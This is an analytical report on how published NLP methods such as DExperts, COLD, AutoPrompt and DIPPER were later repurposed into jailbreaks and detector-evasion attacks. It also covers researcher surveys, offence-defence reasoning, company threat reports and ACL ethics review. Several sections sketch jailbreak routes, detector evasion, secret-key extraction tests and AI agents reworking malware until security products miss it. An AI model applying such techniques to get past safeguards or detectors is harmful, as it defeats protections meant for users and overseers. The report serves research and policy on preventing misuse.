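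The 2019 paper on nucleus sampling does not discuss misuse, and neither does the main text of the 2020 paper on STRAP. This is weak evidence about what the researchers thought, because statements about misuse were not yet usual. In 2023, Kaffee and colleagues still described them as a recent requirement at ACL conferences. Shin and colleagues introduce AutoPrompt as a way to analyse models and also mention some practical advantages, for instance that a prompt takes up far less disk space than a fine-tuned copy of a model.

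Liu and colleagues did write about misuse in their paper on DExperts. Much of its closing ethics section concerns the commercial classifier they used to measure toxicity. Such classifiers overestimate the toxicity of texts that mention minorities, so a tool meant to make online conversation fairer can backfire. They then acknowledge in a single sentence that any controllable detoxification method carries a risk of dual use, because someone could use it to generate hateful text automatically.

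The October 2022 version of COLD has a two-sentence appendix on ethics. Qin and colleagues warn that people could use text generation to produce toxic, biased, offensive or fake information, and they hope their method will help with these problems, since it lets users control what a model writes. They treat the danger as a property of text generation in general and COLD as part of the remedy, and do not mention that a user might supply a harmful constraint.

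Krishna and colleagues were much more direct in the DIPPER paper, which was about evasion. They named college students who want ChatGPT to write their essays as potential attackers, said the paper was not a recipe for them, and called the detectors of the time "not useful in their current state".

| Method and first preprint | What the authors wrote about misuse | Later work | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
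| Nucleus sampling, April 2019 | Nothing | Jailbreaks through decoding settings, October 2023 | 54 |
| AutoPrompt, October 2020 | Introduced as a tool for analysis | Prompt search against safety training, July 2023 | 33 |
| STRAP, October 2020 | Nothing in the main text | Attack on text classifiers, October 2021 | 12 |
| DExperts, May 2021 | Dual use, hateful text | Jailbreak at the decoding stage, January 2024 (borrowing uncertain) | 32 |
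| COLD, February 2022 | Toxic, biased, offensive or fake text | Adaptation for testing safety-trained models, February 2024 | 24 |
| DIPPER, March 2023 | Students evading detectors | Evasion, in the same paper | 0 |

Each gap is the time between the two papers' first preprints, rounded to the nearest month. COLD's gap drops to 16 months if measured from the version with the ethics appendix.

### A target that did not exist yet

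Four of the later works attacked safety training. They appeared 24 to 54 months after the methods in the table, but only 8 to 15 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The long gaps therefore mostly reflect how early the methods came out, rather than how long it took anyone to notice what the methods could do. Once safety-trained chatbots were in everyday use, researchers began attacking them within about a year, using whatever techniques were available. These four cases were chosen because an attack followed, so they cannot establish a rule, but they make it doubtful that a closer look at the original papers would have helped much in foreseeing the attacks.

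When Liu and colleagues published DExperts, the public had no safety-trained assistant to jailbreak. Liu's team could have imagined one, but warning that their method might someday defeat a kind of training that hardly existed would have been speculation, and no reviewer could reasonably have demanded it. Qin and colleagues had a little more information by October 2022, because the InstructGPT paper had appeared.

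STRAP's target, classifiers for abusive language, was already in use, and the paper contained hints of the attack. Krishna and colleagues list hiding an author's identity among the uses of style transfer, which means defeating software that identifies who wrote a text. They also count a drop in a style classifier's accuracy after paraphrasing as a success. They cite the 2018 work on adversarial paraphrases, but as an example of adversarial defence. The attack on classifiers followed within a year. Of the papers without a warning, a warning would have been easiest to write for this one.

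The misuse of AutoPrompt was partly foreseeable. Its search method had already been used as an attack in 2019, and two of AutoPrompt's five researchers had worked on that attack, so they knew what the technique could do to a model. They did not know which safeguard it would later be used against, since safety-trained chatbots were still two years away.

Foreseeing this misuse looks easier in hindsight than it was. Liu and colleagues compared DExperts with four earlier methods for controlling text, Plug and Play Language Models, GeDi, CTRL and DAPT, and mentioned a fifth, FUDGE, from about the same time. A reviewer in 2021 who worried about steering would have had to worry about all six. COLD was distinctive in accepting any differentiable goal, which a suspicious reader might have noticed. But that generality also made it useful, and a reviewer who treated generality as a warning sign would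 have flagged a lot of harmless work.

Kaffee and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Marchant and Pope to argue against forbidding lines of research, partly because nobody can predict which advances will have harmful applications. That claim is too strong for DIPPER and probably for STRAP, but it is fairly accurate for the methods that researchers later used to attack safety training.

### Specific enough to act on

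Liu and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both warned of harmful text, which is what a successful jailbreak usually produces, so by a lenient standard they predicted correctly. But neither group named a safeguard that someone might defeat, and this omission matters more for prevention. Researchers who expect an attack on safety training can test their method on a safety-trained model and warn its developers. They can do much less if they expect only "offensive" text, because every text generator can produce it.

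Liu and colleagues could have written more exactly that changing a sign in their formula makes the output more toxic instead of less, but that would still not have led them to think of refusals.

COLD also illustrates why a yes on a checklist is poor evidence that anyone thought hard about the question. On the NeurIPS checklist, Qin and colleagues answered yes to whether they had discussed potential negative societal impacts, but their discussion was two sentences in the appendix. They also answered that they had included their code and, a few questions later, that they had included no new assets, although the form lists code as an example of an asset. They probably made this harmless slip because they took "assets" to mean data.

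### What researchers name when asked

Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people working in NLP between April and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. They recruited 256 participants through Twitter, mailing lists and Reddit, 48 of whom finished the questionnaire. Of these, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, 31.8% said they took no steps, the most common answer. Another 22.7% tried to pick tasks that seemed hard to misuse, such as niche tasks that "(hopefully) can't be generalised", but this strategy excludes the general methods that researchers most want to find.

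The 46% comes from only 48 answers, so random error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 32% to 60%. The respondents were also not a random sample. Nearly all worked in Europe or North America, with three in Asia and one in Africa. Kaffee and colleagues add that people interested in misuse were more likely to finish a survey about it. The survey therefore probably overstates how much the field worries about misuse and understates how many people do nothing about it.

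The harms that respondents listed often included manipulation, such as disinformation, as well as surveillance and the oppression of marginalised groups. Some mentioned fraud, plagiarism, censorship and military uses, but no category covers attacks on the safeguards of other AI systems. Respondents also rated how vulnerable their tasks were to misuse, from 1 to 5. Text generation averaged 3.8, while interpretability, the study of what models have learned and how they work, averaged 3.0 and came ninth of eleven areas. AutoPrompt fits best under interpretability, so anyone who had ranked papers by their area's rating would have put it near the bottom.

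Kaffee and colleagues used these answers to draw up a checklist of eight questions for authors, four of which are about whether the work could serve surveillance, the military, oppression or manipulation. For COLD, an honest answer to the manipulation question would be yes, as it would be for almost any text generator, and none of the questions would have led its authors to consider safety training. Kaffee and colleagues left plagiarism off the checklist because it concerned only a specific field, although it would have been the most relevant item for DIPPER.

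Jailbreaks and paraphrasing attacks were well known by October 2024, when van Miltenburg surveyed the text-generation group for ACL's executive board. The 23 respondents named many harms, including fake news, scams, impersonation and lost creative jobs, but van Miltenburg's list includes neither jailbreaks nor detector evasion. The closest entries are students having a model write their assignments and books that paraphrase other people's work to get around copyright.

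Respondents did suggest safeguards as remedies, namely detectors, watermarks and guard rails that make a model refuse certain tasks. Van Miltenburg warns that technical fixes have side effects, such as false accusations against students, but no suggestion on the list addresses the possibility that other research in the field might defeat the fixes. One respondent did refer to the literature on language model safety, where jailbreaks are a standard topic.

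The survey's wording may explain part of the omission, because a question about negative effects of "NLG technology" (natural language generation) makes people more likely to think of products than of a method in a colleague's paper. The sample was also tiny, about 5% of the mailing list. Van Miltenburg collected no details about the respondents and gave no overall counts of the harms they named, so the list cannot show how common any concern was.

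Two of the 23 objected to the survey itself. One was the respondent who brought up matches, hammers and kitchen sinks. The other accepted that people could misuse the technology, like any other, but wrote "I don't see the specificity to NLG technology". The second objection is more useful, because most of the listed harms come from fluent text being easy to produce. No single paper causes them, and one author can do little to prevent them.

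### Language models as forecasters

A language model could read every submission and write as many misuse scenarios as a conference wanted. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on 51 recent ACL papers from five areas, including text generation, interpretability and fairness. Three 2025 models each wrote one proposal per paper for misusing its data, tools or methods. The same models then scored all the proposals from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

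The models proposed a misuse for every paper. For one that presented a toolkit for measuring bias in language models, GPT-4.1 proposed using the toolkit to find biases that tests overlook. That proposal scored 5 for harmfulness and 4.33 overall. The table shows the average overall scores.

| Judge | GPT-4.1's proposals | Grok-3's proposals | Gemini-2.5-pro's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.48 |
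| Grok-3 | 3.96 | 4.09 | 4.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 3.65 | 3.54 | 3.79 |

If a conference sent a paper to ethics review whenever its proposal scored at least 4, every proposal by GPT-4.1 or Grok-3 would trigger a review with GPT-4.1 as judge, because their lowest scores were 4.33 and 4. With Gemini-2.5-pro as judge, at least half of each model's proposals would score below 4, because no model's median score was above 3.67.

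A conference could correct for differences in strictness by setting a separate threshold for each judge. Agreement on which papers are best would matter more, and average scores can't be used to tell whether the judges agree. GPT-4.1 would be a poor choice either way, because its scores varied too little (standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.25) to be much use for ranking papers.

The judges agreed most closely on harmfulness and less on feasibility and soundness. Screening would benefit more from agreement on the latter two. Anyone can agree that mass manipulation would be bad, but a reviewer needs to know whether a particular paper makes it easier.

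Hashemi and colleagues also see signs that the models favour their own work. The averages hardly support this, since GPT-4.1 gave its highest average to Gemini-2.5-pro's proposals, and Grok-3 rated its own only 0.02 above Gemini's. A more worrying problem is that GPT-4.1 credited one proposal with naming its data set when it had named none, a mistake the other two judges noticed.

The choice of papers limits what the study can show about automated screening. Hashemi and colleagues picked all 51 because they looked open to misuse, and included no ordinary papers for comparison. They also used no human judges, and nobody tested whether the proposals would work. The models can evidently write a plausible misuse for papers of this kind, but the study does not test whether they can distinguish such papers from ordinary ones. A model that finds a misuse for every paper would not help a conference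 screen submissions. Newer models may be better judges, but they would also need to be tested on ordinary papers.

Even a fairly good screener would produce mostly false alarms. If one in 100 of the 17,087 submissions to ACL Rolling Review's May 2026 cycle were later used in an attack, a screener that flagged 80% of those and 20% of the others would flag about 3,520 papers. About 137 of them, or one in 26, would later be used in an attack. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that human evaluation remains essential. They may be right, but the two surveys give little reason to think that human experts would have named these attacks either.

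### Whether a warning changes the release

Liu and colleagues, Qin and colleagues, and Krishna and colleagues all discussed misuse and released their code. Krishna and colleagues also released their paraphrasing model, DIPPER, and its data so that others could test detectors against the model.

Naming a problem did change other parts of the work. Liu and colleagues worried about biased toxicity classifiers, so they also had people rate the texts. Krishna and colleagues published the retrieval defence alongside their attack. The defence gave developers something to build on, although *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* cites later work in which repeated paraphrasing reduced the accuracy of retrieval by 75%. In both cases the researchers had identified a problem they could measure. For the risk of hateful text, however, Liu and colleagues referred readers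 to a broader discussion elsewhere and hoped for future work.

Some researchers see openness as a safeguard. One suggestion in van Miltenburg's survey was to release as much as possible so that others can examine it. Some of Kaffee and colleagues' respondents did limit access to their work, which can also shut out legitimate users. Few researchers hold anything back, though probably not mainly out of indifference. In another 2022 survey of the field, which Kaffee and colleagues cite, 59% agreed that it is unethical to build easily misusable systems. Practical help is also scarce, as only 37.5% of Kaffee and colleagues' respondents felt positive about their institutions' support on such questions.

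Timing is another obstacle. Kaffee and colleagues' respondents mostly considered misuse while choosing an idea or writing the paper, and less often after submission or publication. For DExperts and COLD, the relevant change came after publication, when millions of people began using safety-trained chatbots. By then the code was public, and authors rarely have a reason to revisit the ethics section of an old paper.

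Review could also happen before the work starts. Kaffee and colleagues describe a board, proposed by Bernstein and colleagues in 2021, that examines research proposals for risks to society. In a trial, the board's comments influenced the proposals. Researchers can still change direction easily at that stage, but they also know least about what they will end up building. A board reviewing the plan for DExperts would have been even less likely than the paper's reviewers to think of attacks on chatbots that did not yet exist.

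## What publication adds for attackers and defenders

The researchers behind DExperts, COLD and DIPPER all discussed misuse and released their code anyway. Whether they should have held something back depends on how much the release helped attackers and how much it helped the people trying to stop them. The argument for restraint has three premises:

- Attackers would not have the method if nobody had published it.
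- They are able to use it, and some of them do.
- Defenders gain less from the publication than attackers do.

If any of these is false, restraint does little for security and may even harm it.

### The offence-defence balance

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out when such premises hold. It responds to a dispute over GPT-2, whose larger versions OpenAI held back in 2019 because it feared mass-produced fake news and reviews. OpenAI and its critics both borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually warn the maker of a faulty program before publishing. Two master's students rebuilt GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. One of them compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the roughly one-month delay common for software flaws.

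Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the comparison holds. For attackers, they ask whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from one another. They also ask whether attackers read research, and whether a publication contains enough to act on. The people who benefit most are in a "Goldilocks zone". They are skilled enough to apply a published method but not to invent it. One way to write this is

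gain = P(can use the method if published) − P(would have it anyway)

The table uses invented numbers to show how the gain rises and falls with skill.

| Attacker | Can use it if published | Would have it anyway | Gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 0% | 5 points |
| Skilled programmer | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| Well-funded laboratory | 95% | 85% | 10 points |

Researchers often defend publishing by arguing that another group would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. That is a lot to ask of a single author, since withholding DExperts would have achieved little when half a dozen similar methods were in print. The question is more reasonable for a conference, which sets rules for thousands of papers at once.

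How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists and how easily it spreads. Software flaws do well on all four counts, and the software's maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Publishing a flaw in a lock helps defenders much less. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system.

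Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that attacks that use AI tend to exploit social habits nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

This reasoning fits detector evasion better than jailbreaks. Setting essays as homework is a social habit that schools can't replace quickly. A jailbreak of a chatbot on a company's own servers is closer to a software flaw, because the company can change the model for every customer at once. A jailbreak of a downloaded model is more like the master key, because the company can't change the copies people already have.

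### A method, an attack paper and a tool

COLD is a general method that few attackers would have invented, so publication gave them something new, but not nearly enough to act on. Using it against safety training took a new goal, access to a model's inner workings and a research project. Defenders also gained little, because the 2022 paper has nothing about safeguards. With so little gained on either side, the decision to publish depends on the method's ordinary scientific value. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude scientific value from their framework, which they offer as only one input to a decision.

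The 2024 paper that adapted COLD into a jailbreak attack let anyone able to run research code use the attack without having to develop it themselves. It also gave developers a specific attack to test against. It was less useful as a general warning, because chatbot developers already knew about jailbreaks by then.

DIPPER was released as a working tool, including its 11 billion trained parameters. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that released code mainly helps less skilled people, because experts can rebuild it from the paper, and that released weights help those who can't afford to train a model. Releasing DIPPER's weights therefore made it usable by many more people than the paper alone would have, although anyone with access to GPT-3.5 already had a rough substitute. The release also let developers of detectors test their products against DIPPER.

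Publishing a detector as a safeguard carries an extra risk, because evaders can use it to check their own work. Shevlane and Dafoe cite an example from the team behind Grover, the 2019 fake-news model. When the team used its detector to filter Grover's articles, those that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them.

Under this framework, the argument for restraint in publishing is strongest for finished tools and weakest for general methods. Most of the benign work that attackers repurposed in this history consists of general methods.

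### What offenders use

Academic researchers carried out nearly all the known conversions, including those of COLD and STRAP. This is partly because researchers publish what they do and criminals don't.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to look beyond the literature, though it predates most attacks on chatbots. It argues that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems and that security staff have therefore not made research-style attacks a priority. Gradients are the calculations used in COLD and automatic prompt search to decide what to change. Apruzzese and colleagues found no case involving gradients in a public database of AI incidents. They then obtained data from a security company whose detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector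 could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and the few others that the researchers examined closely used tricks that had been known for decades.

The effort and expense of an attack probably explain much of this. Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past detectors in as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal would probably accept the extra attempts to finish sooner, yet research papers usually count an attack's attempts and ignore the time people spend on it. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

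Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes jailbreak attempts against its Gemini models as basic and based on publicly available prompts. According to TechTarget, the attempts failed, and Google saw no "original or persistent attempts" at attacks of this kind. Fortune (2025) describes one group that tried to get malicious code using several public jailbreak prompts. By November 2025, Google was reporting attackers who gave the model a cover story, such as posing as students, which takes skill at deception but no knowledge of decoding.

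OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams and covert influence campaigns, whose operators typically combined AI with more traditional tools. The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) are more advanced and include a Russian espionage operation that used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had described the same method of theft and malware delivery in July 2026. Even here, the new element was the automation of known kinds of intrusion.

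Offenders do use published material, at least when they can paste it in or run it unmodified. Anthropic found that both criminals and state services now use a method it first documented in one suspected state-sponsored campaign, and that freely available software reproduces many of the necessary tools. None of these reports describes an offender who built an attack from a harmless NLP paper. Vendors of humanizer services might have done this, but they rarely disclose what they built on.

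### Not observed and not happening

Apruzzese and colleagues end their talk by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "we cannot prove it (yet)". Their poster uses the legal term *probatio diabolica*, which means a proof that is practically impossible to provide. An attacker who used gradients would have no reason to announce it, and the resulting web page might look like any other odd page.

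AI companies see more misuse than a public database records, but they study other aspects of it. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and classified the activity using a standard catalogue of the techniques that hackers use against their victims. They did not classify how users got past Claude's refusals, if there were any, so the study can't settle whether anyone used a published jailbreak.

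Rare methods are also easy to miss. If 1% of 832 offenders used a method from a research paper and investigators recognised one in ten of those uses, the investigators would have a more than 40% chance of finding none.

A more serious gap is that company threat reports cover hosted services but miss downloaded models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open ones to avoid monitoring. Repurposed decoding methods mostly need access that only a downloaded model allows, so the reports miss the models on which these methods work best. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* says that AI security researchers are "mainly observing ourselves" and lack insight into how attackers behave outside the laboratory.

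Google's 2025 finding is reasonable evidence that research-style attacks on its own service were rare at the time, because Google was looking for them. There is hardly any evidence either way for downloaded models, and this should not be taken as reassurance. However, an offender with a downloaded model may not need an elaborate method, since in 2023 changing the decoding settings was often enough.

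### How far to trust reported success rates

The danger of an attack paper also depends on whether the attack works as well as reported. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, checked 72 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 and 2024 for nine common methodological problems. About half of the papers concerned the security of language models themselves, and the rest used language models for other security work. Every paper had at least one problem, and the papers' own authors discussed only 15.7% of the problems found.

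The most common problem was failing to identify the model precisely, which affected 73.6% of the papers throughout and another 12.5% in part. None of these papers mentioned the problem. A name such as GPT-4 covers several versions released over time, and downloadable models also circulate as compressed copies that store each weight with fewer bits. In 47% of the papers, the authors also applied findings from particular models to others they hadn't tested, often larger ones.

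To measure how much the exact version matters, Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key and told them to keep it confidential. They then made about 1,000 attempts to extract it from each version, using the same 16 kinds of attack. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and the next in 16.1%, a far larger difference than chance would explain. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 1.0% to 0.1% between May and August 2024. These models are old, but the problem applies to any product that changes while keeping the same name. Compression had larger and less predictable effects. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on copies from two suppliers, Ollama and TheBloke.

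| Model and supplier | Uncompressed | 4 bits per weight | 2 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 18.2% | 15.5% | 69.5% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 19.4% | 58.2% | 67.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 6.1% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 11.2% | 29.6% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 21.2% | 16.9% | 32.3% |

Evertz and colleagues observe that heavily compressed models appear more vulnerable. That is true of CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, but Ollama's 2-bit copy of Llama 2 was harder to attack than the uncompressed model. Attacks on 4-bit CodeLlama succeeded either 15% or 58% of the time, depending on who supplied the copy, so a paper that specifies only "CodeLlama, 4-bit" leaves the expected rate unclear. Leaking a key is also a different failure from answering a harmful request, so the figures show how unstable such measurements are but don't measure how dangerous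 the models were.

Scoring is another source of error. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that yes-or-no scoring can overstate an attack's success, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be of little use to a criminal. The paper's automated judges also tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

Attack papers may still be right that a weakness exists, but the success rates they report are much less reliable. As a result, an attacker may find that a published method fails on the model they are targeting, and a developer may spend months on a problem that affected only one version of somebody else's product.

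### What defenders get out of it

Published attacks give developers examples to train on. The clearest result in this history is the 2024 work on shallow safety training, in which a known weakness in decoding settings led to a fix that stopped most such attacks on the model tested. Attackers and defenders also exchange some information privately. Google pays outside researchers who report weaknesses and has used their reports to build a catalogue of attacks. The company used this catalogue to train models that detect malicious instructions hidden in e-mails and files.

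Attacks also become tests. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, built its jailbreak benchmark from techniques that others had already described in research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Maple and colleagues took 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and gave them to eight downloadable models, first in plain form and then disguised by known jailbreaks. They call the loss of safety the resilience gap:

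RG = (share of safe answers to plain requests) − (share of safe answers under attack)

Across the eight models, the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had a mean gap of about 21 points. If all eight models count equally, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero, and three of them gave fewer unsafe answers under attack.

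The larger models may have learned from years of published attacks. But Maple and colleagues list other explanations, including that a model failed to understand the disguised request, or refused because the prompt looked like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asked for. A model that refuses for that second reason would also refuse harmless requests written in a similar style. The benchmark can't yet separate these explanations because it covers only eight models and its judges make mistakes. It does give developers a common measure, and it could not have been built without published attacks.

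The main objection to this defence of publishing is that some weaknesses never go away. Maple and colleagues consider disclosure especially risky when an attack works on many models or on released weights that nobody can patch centrally. A developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the old one from people's computers. Shallow safety training is one such weakness. It affects every model trained that way, and the 2024 fix helps only those whose developers apply it.

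The damage from a permanent weakness in an old model is limited, however, because the model stays roughly as capable as it was at release. If a 2023 model contains little information that would help a serious criminal, a reliable way past its refusals won't help much either. The objection to publishing therefore becomes stronger as companies release more capable models for download, and it applies much more to a finished attack on such a model than to a decoding method.

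### When software can read the paper and write the code

AI coding agents have weakened the traditional reply to worries about repurposing, which was that it takes expertise. These agents can work through a technical description, write the program and correct it until it runs. COLD's adaptation had seemed to support the traditional reply, since the inventor of the original method helped to carry it out.

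Anthropic's 2026 report concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored teams and individuals. In one example, a lone political hacker with stolen access keys ran a campaign against several victims, which Anthropic says would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic notes that it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports similar findings from Google.

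The larger sample supports the same conclusion. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 80% had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The share of users rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. The exact figure deserves little weight because Claude graded skill from each user's prompts and the sample included only users who had been caught.

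All of this evidence concerns breaking into computers, and nobody in these studies measured how well an agent turns a harmless NLP paper into an attack. Still, rebuilding a published method is mostly programming and debugging, which agents evidently do well for criminals. It is less certain how well agents can choose what to build. Hashemi and colleagues found that language models can propose a misuse for almost any paper, but those proposals remain untested.

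Agents make published knowledge easier to use, but as they improve they also make it less necessary. In the invented example above, suppose an agent raises the novice's chance of using a published method from 5% to 50%. Publication then adds 50 points instead of 5, and withholding the code no longer protects much, because the agent can write it from the equations. Withholding the weights still helps, because training a large model costs money. But if the same agent had a 40% chance of finding the method without the paper, publication would add only 10 points.

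Detector evasion may already be close to that later stage. In the Russian operation, AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and kept reworking it until the products no longer did. The agents needed a detector to test against, but not a research paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also considers attackers who use guesswork, which is easy for a machine, instead of calculating gradients.

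Making repurposing easier doesn't necessarily lead to more of it. Apruzzese and colleagues reason that attackers choose whatever takes the fewest resources, and AI also makes cover stories and ordinary phishing easier to produce. Research methods become attractive when good defences stop simpler methods from working. The picture from 2022 is also becoming outdated. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes attackers moving beyond basic prompting to groups of AI agents that work on their own.

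Defenders have the same agents as attackers and, at the large companies, more computing power and full access to their own models. They can rebuild a new attack soon after it appears and test every product against it. Access rules can also favour defenders. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models block prohibited requests such as ransomware development, while a verification programme lets security professionals continue work that attackers might also do.

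The defender's task is harder, though. An attacker needs only one variant that works, while a defender has to stop the variants without refusing innocent users, which SafeDecoding did not manage, and then get the fix to everyone affected. Anthropic warns that, at least in theory, capable attackers can now get around traditional detection faster than defenders can develop and deploy it. A company that runs its own model has a fair chance of keeping up, but a school that buys a detector has to wait for its vendor, and a small firm using a downloaded model may not know it needs a fix.

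## Ethics review at NLP conferences

NLP conferences have had ethics reviews since at least 2020. Ethics review seems like a good place to ask about repurposing, because reviewers read a paper before its formal publication and can request changes. But most of the rules deal with how researchers treat data and people, and they are poorly suited to a paper about decoding or paraphrasing.

### From submission to decision

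ACL uses the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). According to ACL's *Ethics FAQ*, written for its 2021 conference, authors have to honour the code, and the conference may reject a paper on ethical grounds alone. Two of the code's principles are relevant to misuse: avoiding harm, and thoroughly evaluating computer systems, including their possible risks.

Authors encounter these principles in the Responsible NLP Research checklist, which they fill in when they submit to ACL Rolling Review. Most of its questions concern data, experiments and annotators, but question A2 is "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" The guidance lists disinformation, surveillance, energy use, loss of privacy and adversarial attacks as examples. Under the guidance, authors should also consider dual use, which is defined more broadly than in Kaffee and colleagues' work because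 it also covers harm from systems that work as intended and from systems that give wrong answers. Authors who answer yes name the relevant section of their paper, and those who answer no explain why.

Reviewers, or the editors who supervise them, can flag a paper for ethics review and are supposed to give a reason. Ethics chairs review the flags, drop those that need no further work and send each remaining paper to one ethics reviewer. Under ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, the ethics reviewer looks for substantial ethical issues, links each one to the ACM code where possible and suggests how the authors could address it.

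Reviewers can even suggest that authors withhold the work's artefacts. One sample review in the guidelines concerns an imaginary system that would expose people as gay or transgender, sometimes wrongly. The reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data and code.

At the 2021 conference, the ethics committee recommended accepting a paper as it was, accepting it on conditions or rejecting it. The program chairs, who oversee paper selection, made the final decision. The committee also read the final version of any paper accepted on conditions, and the conference would reject the paper if its authors had not met the conditions.

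### How the rules treat general methods

ACL Rolling Review counts an issue as "substantial" if the work carries an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. This standard works well for outliers, such as a data set full of stolen private messages, but poorly for repurposing, because the methods that attackers later borrowed were normal when they appeared. DExperts, for instance, resembled so many other methods in 2021 that a reviewer would have had no grounds to call it unusual. ACL Rolling Review adds that norms evolve, but reviewers can only apply the norms that exist when they review a paper.

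Papers on general methods can also satisfy question A2 easily. ACL Rolling Review writes that "we expect many papers to be foundational research", without ties to particular applications, and only encourages authors to discuss risks if they see a path to an application. "Not answering positively to a question is not grounds for rejection", although a submission that systematically leaves out both section numbers and explanations is rejected without review. A separate ethics section is also optional, and Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, tell reviewers that its absence alone does not justify a flag.

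The 2021 advice to authors had a similar gap. It included a good question about potential misuse and how to prevent it, but placed it under papers on NLP applications, such as essay scoring or chatbots. Other parts covered new data sets, personal characteristics and heavy use of computing power, so a paper on how to choose the next token didn't clearly fit anywhere.

It is unclear whether ethics review covers repurposing. ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, a compilation of advice from several committees, would limit ethics chairs to issues "in the execution of the research". But it also lists dual use, including a failure to consider harmful applications, among the issues ethics reviewers may raise. On the narrow reading, an ethics chair would have no grounds to object to COLD, because carrying out the research harmed nobody.

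Ethics reviewers are not required to check equations. This is reasonable, since they are often recruited for other expertise and the technical reviewers have already read the mathematics. But the risk in DExperts is easiest to see in its equation, where the sign determines whether the method steers text toward or away from an attribute such as toxicity.

These rules are defensible for the work that ethics reviewers mostly do. Without them, the chairs would have to consider every parser and translation system that somebody could imagine being misused. But together the rules mean that a general method with a harmless demonstration will usually pass without an ethics reviewer reading it.

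### How often reviewers object

ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* collects figures from the chairs. The conferences include EMNLP, which specialises in empirical methods, and NAACL and EACL, the conferences of ACL's North American and European chapters.

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed for ethics | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
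| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL-IJCNLP 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

EMNLP 2020 rejected 40% of the papers that its ethics chairs examined, but it consulted them only after ordinary reviewing had ended, so they probably saw only the most worrying cases. The other six conferences rejected 18 of 611 reviewed papers on ethical grounds, about 3%. Even at ACL 2025, which had the most rejections, the chairs found no real issue in 24 of the 154 papers and only minor issues in another 68.

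Many flags never led to a review. At ACL 2024, the chairs sent 56 of 391 flagged papers, or one in seven, for ethics review. Alikhani and Prabhakaran describe the usual reasons. A "huge majority" of flags had an empty justification field or an entry such as "None", and many others mentioned only a missing section.

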